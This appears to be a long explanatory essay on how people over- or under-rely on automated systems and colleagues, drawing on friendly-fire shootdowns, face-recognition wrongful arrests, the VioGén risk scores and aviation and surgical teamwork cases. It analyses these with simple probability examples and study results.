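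The 2003 crews made commission errors by acting on a false label. The Gettysburg's crew came closer to an omission error, because they assumed their equipment was working and would have shown them a friendly aircraft. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

We can calculate how much that belief matters. Suppose that, before any IFF query, an approaching object is 20 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, which never replies to a query.

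| Share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Odds of a missile after no reply | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (IFF working well) | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 50% (IFF failing half the time) | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The operator gets no IFF reply in either row, so someone who doesn't know that the IFF is faulty will read a 9% chance of a missile as an 83% chance. The Tornado's crew didn't know about their fault either. A working light or a warning in the cockpit would have told them that their own side's IFF could no longer identify them.

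The Gettysburg's crew had little practice working with the rest of its group, which made it harder for them to notice that something was wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. A group official told investigators that they never had a chance to learn from working together. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), people throughout the crew failed to spot warning signs or speak up, and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

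The investigation put most of the blame on the captain. It judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to the ship. That information included a radio call of "Stop shooting at us" after the first engagement, but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's public summary, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser as causes, but not the failed equipment. Navy officials told The War Zone, however, that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system its cruisers and destroyers use. A more careful captain might have held fire that night, but other ships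 would still have had the same fault.

### Stanislav Petrov's disbelief

Crews can also kill people by rejecting correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of under-reliance. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under great stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. *Machine Failing* uses the same accident as an example of flawed software development. Both explanations can be right if the system held the correct data but made it hard for the crew to use.

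The most famous case of justified distrust happened five years earlier. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, notes that the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks before, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

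Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, because a small one would leave the United States open to retaliation. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though this was weaker evidence, since radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon.

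The stakes also favoured disbelief. For a Patriot crew, firing at a real missile may save their lives. Soviet missiles could not have stopped American ones already on their way, so a launch in response would have prevented little of the harm from a real attack, while a launch in response to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. In the rule for acting, C(miss) is then small compared with C(false alarm), and the evidence has to be close to certain before responding makes sense. (A country may still want its enemies to believe that it would retaliate, but this is a reason for having the policy, not for believing a particular alarm.)

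Petrov reasoned well, but being right once is weak evidence of that. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night. People remember Petrov because the alarm was false, so his story isn't evidence of how often officers in his position would wrongly dismiss a real one. We also don't know that the world would have ended if he had believed the warning. Others would have decided whether to launch, and they might have had doubts of their own.

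### An experiment with 9,000 people

These cases involve a few people under extreme pressure. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how a much larger group used AI advice in a task with a military setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities.

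Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer to match it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

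Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They scored each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it, then estimated how the chance of switching after AI advice varied with each score.

| Measure | Chance of switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
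|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the shape the researchers predicted, but its upper end is uncertain because few participants scored high. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so some other difference between experts and beginners could explain part of the pattern.

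A bigger problem is that switching isn't the same as over-reliance, because the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. The overall switching rate of 23% also understates how readily people gave way. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser would have disagreed with people in about half the rounds. If they switched only then, they gave way in about 46% of disagreements.

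In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Neither factor made a significant difference to how often the civilians switched.

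Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the cadets needed less advice, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice switched less. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Average scores for trust in AI were almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians, which is another sign that stated trust is a poor guide to reliance.

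No one in either experiment was in danger or under orders, and no one could die from a wrong answer. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while the Patriot crews saw the computer's label first and couldn't see the aircraft to judge for themselves. The experiments are useful evidence about who is open to AI advice, but we can't use them to estimate how often a tired crew under attack would follow wrong advice.

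### Maven and the school in Minab

Patriot and Aegis help crews defend themselves against something approaching, while targeting systems help commanders choose what to attack, often from information that people gathered long before. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI, including image recognition, to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. They cite reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

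On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to reports, outdated target data led to the strike, and warnings to verify the target again were bypassed. Some blame human error, while others argue that the speed of the campaign left too little time for verification. Maven was used in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that it or any other AI selected the school.

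Outdated data can cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the databases that should have prevented it still listed the embassy at its old address. A program can present an old record quickly and clearly, but the record is still out of date. If the reports about Minab are right, people relied too much on the data and too little on the warnings about it, so telling them to trust computers less would address only part of the problem.

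Faster targeting can leave less time to check each target. In an invented example, a force attacks 1,000 targets a day. If 2,000 people work 12 hours each, they have 24 hours of staff time for every target. If only 20 people do, they have about 14 minutes. That may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is still where a drone saw it that morning, but probably not to find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last looked. Commanders could use the time that faster software saves to do more checking, but the software becomes dangerous if they use all of that time to attack more targets.

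Rare errors also become likely when a system is used many times. If one target record in 1,000 has an important error that nobody catches, a campaign against 3,000 targets will include three such errors on average, with only about a 5% chance of including none. In the same way, a small chance of error on each flight added up over the 41,000 coalition flights in 2003.

Someone approved the Minab strike, so "human error" is probably true in some sense, but we can't tell from that label whether the person had the time and information to notice the mistake. Requiring human approval helps only to the extent that it leads to a real check. Only an official inquiry could establish what Maven displayed, how old the record was, who saw the warnings and how long they had.

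Early accounts of military AI can be wrong on these points. Early reports on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected militants, described operators approving strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. Their view relies on later press reporting, so it isn't settled either.

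The same caution applies to the 2026 friendly-fire shootdowns over Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz. Without findings on what the crews knew, nobody can say whether they trusted a faulty system, ignored a sound one or had no useful information. The Gettysburg investigation, which showed that the sailors on watch had not known their IFF was out, took almost a year to become public.

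## Why do police act on wrong computer matches?

Police use face searches to identify an unknown person in a photograph, often a still from a security camera. They rarely have to act on the result within a minute, as a missile crew might. The detectives in the cases described here had weeks or months to check, and could have cleared some of the suspects by looking at bank records or calling an employer. But the checks they relied on mostly repeated the test of whether two faces looked alike, so they were unlikely to expose the mistake.

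### What a face search returns

The software turns the face in the photograph into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of stored photographs such as mugshots and driving-licence pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the people with the highest scores. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote for a lawsuit described below, the list can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, and the right one may be far down it. Normally, at most one person on the list can be the offender.

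If the program lists everyone who scores above a threshold, the expected number of false candidates is:

false candidates = number of photographs × false match rate

The false match rate is the chance that a stranger's photograph scores above the threshold. If a database holds photographs of 10 million different people and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000, a search returns about 100 false candidates. If the offender is in the database and the program finds them, about 1 candidate in 101 is the right one. If the offender isn't in the database, every candidate is false, but the list looks much the same.

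A stricter threshold shortens the list, but the program would also miss more offenders, especially in dark or blurred stills. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a search would return one false candidate on average, and 63% of searches would return at least one. Searching fewer photographs also shortens the list. The St Louis system described in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) holds more than 250,000 mugshots, so a search at the 1 in 100,000 rate would return only two or three false candidates. But the system covers only people the local police have arrested, so the offender is more likely to be missing from it.

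Officers usually care most about the top result. The chance that it is the offender equals the chance that the offender is in the database multiplied by the chance that the program then ranks them first. If these are 40% and 80%, the top result is right 32% of the time, which makes it a good lead. That is enough to justify finding out where the person was on the day of the crime, since this takes little effort and does hardly any harm if the lead is wrong, but it is not enough to justify an arrest.

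### What a "93% match" does not mean

A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale that the software's maker chooses. A score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person, or that 93% of their features agree.

Suppose one stranger in 100,000 would score 93% or more against a particular photograph. A search of 10 million people would find about 100 of them, so if the score were all the police knew, someone with that score would have at best about a 1% chance of being the offender. But if the police compared the photograph only with the ten people who had keys to a burgled office, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000, and the same score would be strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a match is right depends on the base rate, so an officer who hears only "93%" can't work it out.

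### One mistake that looks like three pieces of evidence

When the software picks the wrong person, it picks someone who looks like the offender, so an officer who compares the two photographs will see a resemblance. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan chose Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates and later described in detail how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of a watch thief. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent. The ranking can also sway an expert. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match if the computer had put the print near the top of its list.

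After a computer match, police often show a witness the suspect's photograph among five or so "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. Software chose the suspect out of millions for resembling the offender, so the fillers usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the newspaper that police may in effect trick the witness into choosing the suspect. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* reports that Detroit's police chief has also conceded that going straight from a face search to a line-up can taint the line-up.

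An invented example shows how much value the line-up loses as evidence. In both rows, the suspect has a 32% chance of being guilty before the witness picks them out.

| How police found the suspect | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance of guilt after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence, no special resemblance | 80% | 10% | 79% |
| Face search, close resemblance | 80% | 60% | 39% |

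The witness may be equally sincere and certain in both cases. In the second, the identification adds little, because the witness would probably have picked an innocent lookalike too. The Patriot crews near Karbala had the same problem when they took each other's reports as separate sightings.

An officer can make a weak line-up even less reliable by prompting the witness. In 2021 St Louis police showed six photographs to a security guard who had almost no memory of being attacked because of a brain injury. The guard put Christopher Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man. When he wavered, a detective encouraged him to imagine the remaining two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lead detective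 admitted in court that this had not been a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, receipts, fingerprints, height and tattoos, is a much better check on a computer match than having a person compare the same two photographs. European rules on human verification have this problem too if the people verifying a match only look at those photographs.

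### Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams

Robert Dillon is a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. He spent a night in jail. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, they did so after he sent them text messages suggesting he had worked as usual on the day of the crime.

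The rest of the account comes from Dillon's lawsuit, and a court would have to decide whether it is true. The ACLU alleges that an officer used a mobile phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and that a sergeant at another agency ran a search with those pictures and reported "a 93% match on facial features". The restaurant's manager then chose Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had described the offender as a regular customer, so a man from the other end of the state was an unlikely suspect. Dillon told the investigating officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigating officer requested licence-plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. According to the complaint, he left all of this out of his warrant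 application, and nobody showed the child a photograph.

The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC News they could not comment. The sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a statewide face-search system called FACES, said that search results are never "matches" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because of one. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) had named FACES as the system behind the match, but the amended complaint doesn't name the program. Without knowing which program it was, no one can work out how often it gives photos of two different people a score of 93%.

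Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 and that she was freed on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records placing her more than 1,200 miles from the crime. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

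Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the woman in the footage. She also alleges that he searched with the photo from the fraudster's fake identity card and did not disclose this. If so, even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the person at the bank. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

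One face search led to cases against Kimberlee Williams in three counties, and the police may not have known where the match came from. This account is from Yu and Wessler (2026), two lawyers at the ACLU, which represents her, so it gives one side. A bank investigator sent a picture of a woman who had made fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties were told only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, with no mention of software.

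Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

### How often does this happen?

In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* gave the latest count of wrongful arrests in the United States after a false face match, which is 15. That count includes only cases that became public, and an innocent person who accepts a plea deal may never learn that software had identified them as a suspect. It also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches or arrests to divide it by. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, but most American police departments don't have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records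 of it. By early 2025, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

The total also depends on what counts as a false match. The list of 14 cases that Yu and Wessler published leaves out Jason Vernau, whom The Washington Post included in its count of eight in January 2025. Software had correctly identified Vernau as a customer in a Miami bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The rise from eight cases to 15 also doesn't show that mistakes are becoming more common, because some of the added cases were old. Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public.

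The newspaper's investigation gives a better idea of how police behave. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

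The 65% figure refers to departments with usable records, not to arrests, and those departments may differ from the ones that kept poor records or none. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

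### The rule that a match is only a lead

Police departments and software companies have long told officers that a match is not an identification. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more". The ACLU argues that such warnings have failed, but concedes that it doesn't know whether the cause is automation bias, poor training, pressure to close cases or something else. It wants to ban police from using the technology, as more than 20 American jurisdictions have done.

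The warnings don't specify what an officer should do next. Jacksonville Beach's policy called results "strictly investigative leads" but, according to Dillon's complaint, didn't specify what other evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant. An officer can believe in good faith that arranging a line-up counts as further investigation. Under Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, its police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law.

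A judge who reviews a warrant application should be an independent check, but can consider only what the officer discloses. This limit was an issue in a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 after a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the computer search had returned two different men, and that Osorio's lawsuit doesn't explain why the detective chose him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank.

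On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, let the lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has not decided whether he broke the law. Meredith ruled only that the detective can't escape the lawsuit at this stage by claiming the immunity that often protects American officials.

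Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and courts have ruled both ways in face-search cases. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* describes a case in which an Ohio appeals court reversed an order excluding evidence from a search based on a face match, in September 2025. In Reno, Nevada, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger acknowledged that the arrest required other evidence and that there was none, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

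### Accuracy and benefits

The software can be very accurate. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the best program it tested failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. Those searches mostly used good, front-facing pictures of people who were in the database. The Washington Post quotes Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project as saying that nobody had independently tested the software as police typically use it, with poor stills and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

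NIST also found in 2019 that some programs were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify a Black or Asian person as they were to misidentify a white man. Seven of the eight people in the newspaper's count were Black. Biometric Update reports that differences between groups are now very small in the top-ranked programs, but a police department may not be using one of those. Greater accuracy also would not help someone in the position of Dillon, who is white, if the real offender was missing from the database. A better program might even return a closer lookalike, whom an officer or witness would find harder to reject.

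Police credit face recognition with solving many difficult cases. It helped federal investigators identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the investigators also gathered phone locations and social media posts before obtaining more than 1,200 convictions. A 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues of 268 American cities found that serious violence and murder fell where police adopted the technology, but those cities may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time.

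London's Metropolitan Police has published some of the best field data, on cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and gave 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10, or under 1%, as false. The cameras take clearer pictures than most security systems, the list is far smaller than a database of millions, and an officer can speak to the person before deciding on an arrest. Eight of the 10 false alerts were for Black people. That is too few cases to measure a racial difference precisely, but enough to justify looking for one. The figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

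### Officers who trust the computer when it agrees with them

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers do not believe whatever a computer tells them, although the wrongful arrests could suggest that they do. In the experiment reported in *"Just like I thought"*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to direct police work. Some officers received a recommendation that fitted their professional intuition and others one that went against it, with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that fitted their intuition, and the explanations did not affect their trust.

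This selective reliance protects the public from some bad advice, because an experienced officer may reject a recommendation that looks wrong. But officers also reject good advice when they most need it. Suppose an officer choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, and an aid is right 80% of the time. If the officer follows the aid only when they agree, the officer will still be right 70% of the time, and only the officer's confidence will have changed. For the same reason, Selten and colleagues doubt that a fair system can correct an officer's biases.

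The experiment used hypothetical cases, so the officers' choices had no consequences for anyone. It also differs from a face search, in which the detective starts with no view about who the person is, so the software's answer has nothing to contradict. Once the detective accepts a name, selective reliance can favour the software's answer. If Dillon's account is right, the officer in his case received results from two computer systems. He accepted the one that pointed to Dillon and left the licence-plate search, which did not, out of the warrant application.

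### VioGén and the risk of another attack

Police also use software to estimate what someone might do. Since 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén to judge the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the abuse, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. For most of the system's history, the levels ran from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional phone calls to constant guarding.

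Officers can raise the computer's level if they think it is too low, but they rarely do. An audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that they kept the computer's level in about 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for its investigation *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024).

Agreement alone doesn't prove over-reliance. The rules here didn't let officers lower the level, so an officer who thought it was too high would still count as agreeing. To show over-reliance, we would need to know how often officers kept a level that was too low when they had information that should have made them raise it.

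Satariano and Toll Pifarré report that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk had reported being harmed again. An officer who took "low" to mean "safe" would be wrong about roughly one low-rated woman in seven. In a judicial review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Far more women had low ratings than high ones, so many of the deaths could fall in that group even if the system ranked risks well.

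The formula also uses only what the officer enters, and a frightened woman may not tell a stranger everything in her first interview. An officer who notices her fear has evidence that the score may not reflect, which is a good reason to let officers raise the score. In January 2025 Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which no longer has the "negligible" level.

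## When does trust between colleagues make work less safe?

Detectives often backed up a wrong face match by asking another person to look at the same two photographs. A second person helps only if they can see the mistake and are willing to point it out. People admit errors and raise doubts more readily with colleagues they trust, but trust can also lead them to think they don't need to check.

### Why teams depend on trust

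Nobody in an operating theatre can do everyone's job. The surgeon relies on the anaesthetist to keep the patient breathing, and has no time to check each drug. A nurse who has half an hour to take over six patients must act on most of what the outgoing nurse says without checking it. Managers may not learn of a mistake that did no visible harm unless the person who made it tells them.

Challenging a colleague also takes trust. In *The Role of Trust in Safety Management*, Flin and Burns use Mayer and colleagues' model to explain why. A worker who stops a job over a safety concern risks looking like a troublemaker, so they have to trust the workmate to take it well and the managers not to punish the delay. Flin and Burns also describe a study of British oil and gas workers, in which people who trusted a workmate more on safety were more likely to say they would challenge that workmate over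 an unsafe act.

If a colleague has always been right, checking their work seems pointless, and questioning it may feel like an insult. The senior person may then take silence as agreement, while the juniors take the senior person's confidence as a sign that everything is under control. This is why Gunia, Kim and Sutcliffe call trust a "double-edged sword" in safety-critical work.

### Tenerife and United 173

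On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was ready to take off from Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 taxied towards it on the same runway in low cloud. According to the cockpit recording in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM copilot reminded the captain that they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. About 30 seconds after the copilot's reminder, the captain released the brakes.

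This time the copilot did not object. He told the tower "we are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the plane was waiting in position. The controller told the KLM crew to stand by, but the Pan Am crew transmitted at the same moment and the two messages interfered. The KLM flight engineer then heard the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear of the runway. He asked twice whether the other aircraft was clear, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. Neither the copilot nor the flight engineer said any more, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, killing 583 people in what is still the deadliest accident in aviation history.

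*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, put the main blame on the captain for taking off without clearance. It also listed as factors the pressure of strict new limits on working hours, the shifting cloud, radio interference and unclear language. The investigators thought the captain's "great prestige" had perhaps made it hard for the rest of the crew to imagine him making such a mistake. This can't be confirmed, because everyone on the KLM aircraft died and the recording can't show what the crew believed. The engineer had noticed the right problem but raised it as a question, which the captain could answer from his own mistaken belief. A call to stop, or to ask the tower, would have been harder to dismiss.

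On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds (6,000 kilograms) of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for an hour.

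At about 5:49 p.m. the gauges showed 5,000 pounds of fuel, enough for 23 minutes. The captain planned to keep flying for another 15 minutes and land with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds, although 15 minutes of flying would leave only about 1,700. The flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel", and the first officer asked several times how much was left. But neither of them worked out aloud how many minutes they had or told the captain to turn for the airport. When the first officer said they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. All four engines stopped, and the crash killed 10 of the 189 people on board.

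The NTSB concluded that the captain failed to monitor the fuel, and that the other two crew members either didn't grasp how serious the shortage was or didn't make him understand it. If they didn't grasp it, training them to speak up would not have been enough. The NTSB also noted that a captain's stature can "exert subtle pressure on his crew to conform", and that a captain may take a first officer's silence as confirmation of a bad decision.

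In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major American airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Captains may take the controls on difficult flights, which would explain some of the imbalance. But we would also expect an imbalance if first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers.

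### Teaching crews to speak up

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to have airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive. Flying's *A Watershed Event* credits the accident with the widespread adoption of crew resource management (CRM), which is training in how to use everyone's knowledge and attention. United started one of the first full programmes in 1981.

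CRM courses teach crews to brief each other on the plan, divide the work so that someone always watches the aircraft, say what they notice, and review the flight afterwards. Captains practise inviting doubts and first officers practise raising them, often during a simulated emergency, though the captain still makes the final decision.

Many courses also teach people to escalate if a colleague doesn't respond. One widely taught sequence is probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The first officer of United 173 might have used it like this when 5,000 pounds of fuel remained:

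| Step | Possible words |
|---|---|
| Probe | "How many minutes of fuel do we have?" |
| Alert | "We have about 20 minutes left, and this plan uses 15 of them." |
| Challenge | "We need to turn for the airport now." |
| Emergency | "I have control. I'm turning for the airport." |

The real first officer did not go beyond the first step until an engine had failed. A fixed sequence helps because a junior pilot under stress doesn't have to invent a polite way to contradict the captain, and a captain who has taken the same course will recognise what the junior pilot is doing.

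Researchers have good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training changes how crews think and behave. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and worked together better. In 2008 O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Neither review could establish that the training prevents accidents. Fatal accidents are so rare that, at the 2024 rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one roughly every 12 years. The airline could therefore learn little by comparing its accident records from before and after the training.

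### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into hospital in England for a routine sinus operation. After giving her the anaesthetic, the doctors could neither insert a breathing tube nor get enough oxygen into her lungs with a mask. The recommended response to this emergency is to make an opening in the front of the neck. Instead, three experienced doctors kept trying to insert a tube for more than 20 minutes. She suffered severe brain damage and died 13 days later.

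One nurse fetched the equipment for opening the airway and told the doctors it was available, but they did not respond. Another booked a bed in intensive care, then cancelled it because the doctors seemed to think she was overreacting. Martin Bromiley, Elaine's husband and an airline pilot, later said that two of the nurses had known what needed to happen but not how to bring it up. He went on to found the Clinical Human Factors Group, which promotes this kind of training in healthcare.

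The nurses had good reason to trust the skill of the doctors, who knew far more about inserting breathing tubes. But people concentrating on a difficult task easily lose track of time, and a nurse standing back could more easily see that the attempts had gone on too long. The nurses needed trust with the specificity that Lee and See describe, which would have let them rely on the doctors' technique while doubting their sense of time. Fetching the equipment was a hint, like the first officer's questions about fuel.

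Enough patients die in hospitals for researchers to test whether team training saves lives. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 US veterans' hospitals. In the 74 that had trained their surgical teams, deaths after surgery fell by 18% in a year, compared with 7% in the 34 that had not yet trained theirs. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme combined checklist-guided briefings with practice in speaking up, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

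### Do surgical checklists save lives?

A checklist can make it easier to question a senior colleague, because a nurse who asks whether the patient has had antibiotics is following the list, not accusing anyone. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and discuss what might go wrong.

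*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist. Its results led health services around the world to adopt checklists quickly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals.

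| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

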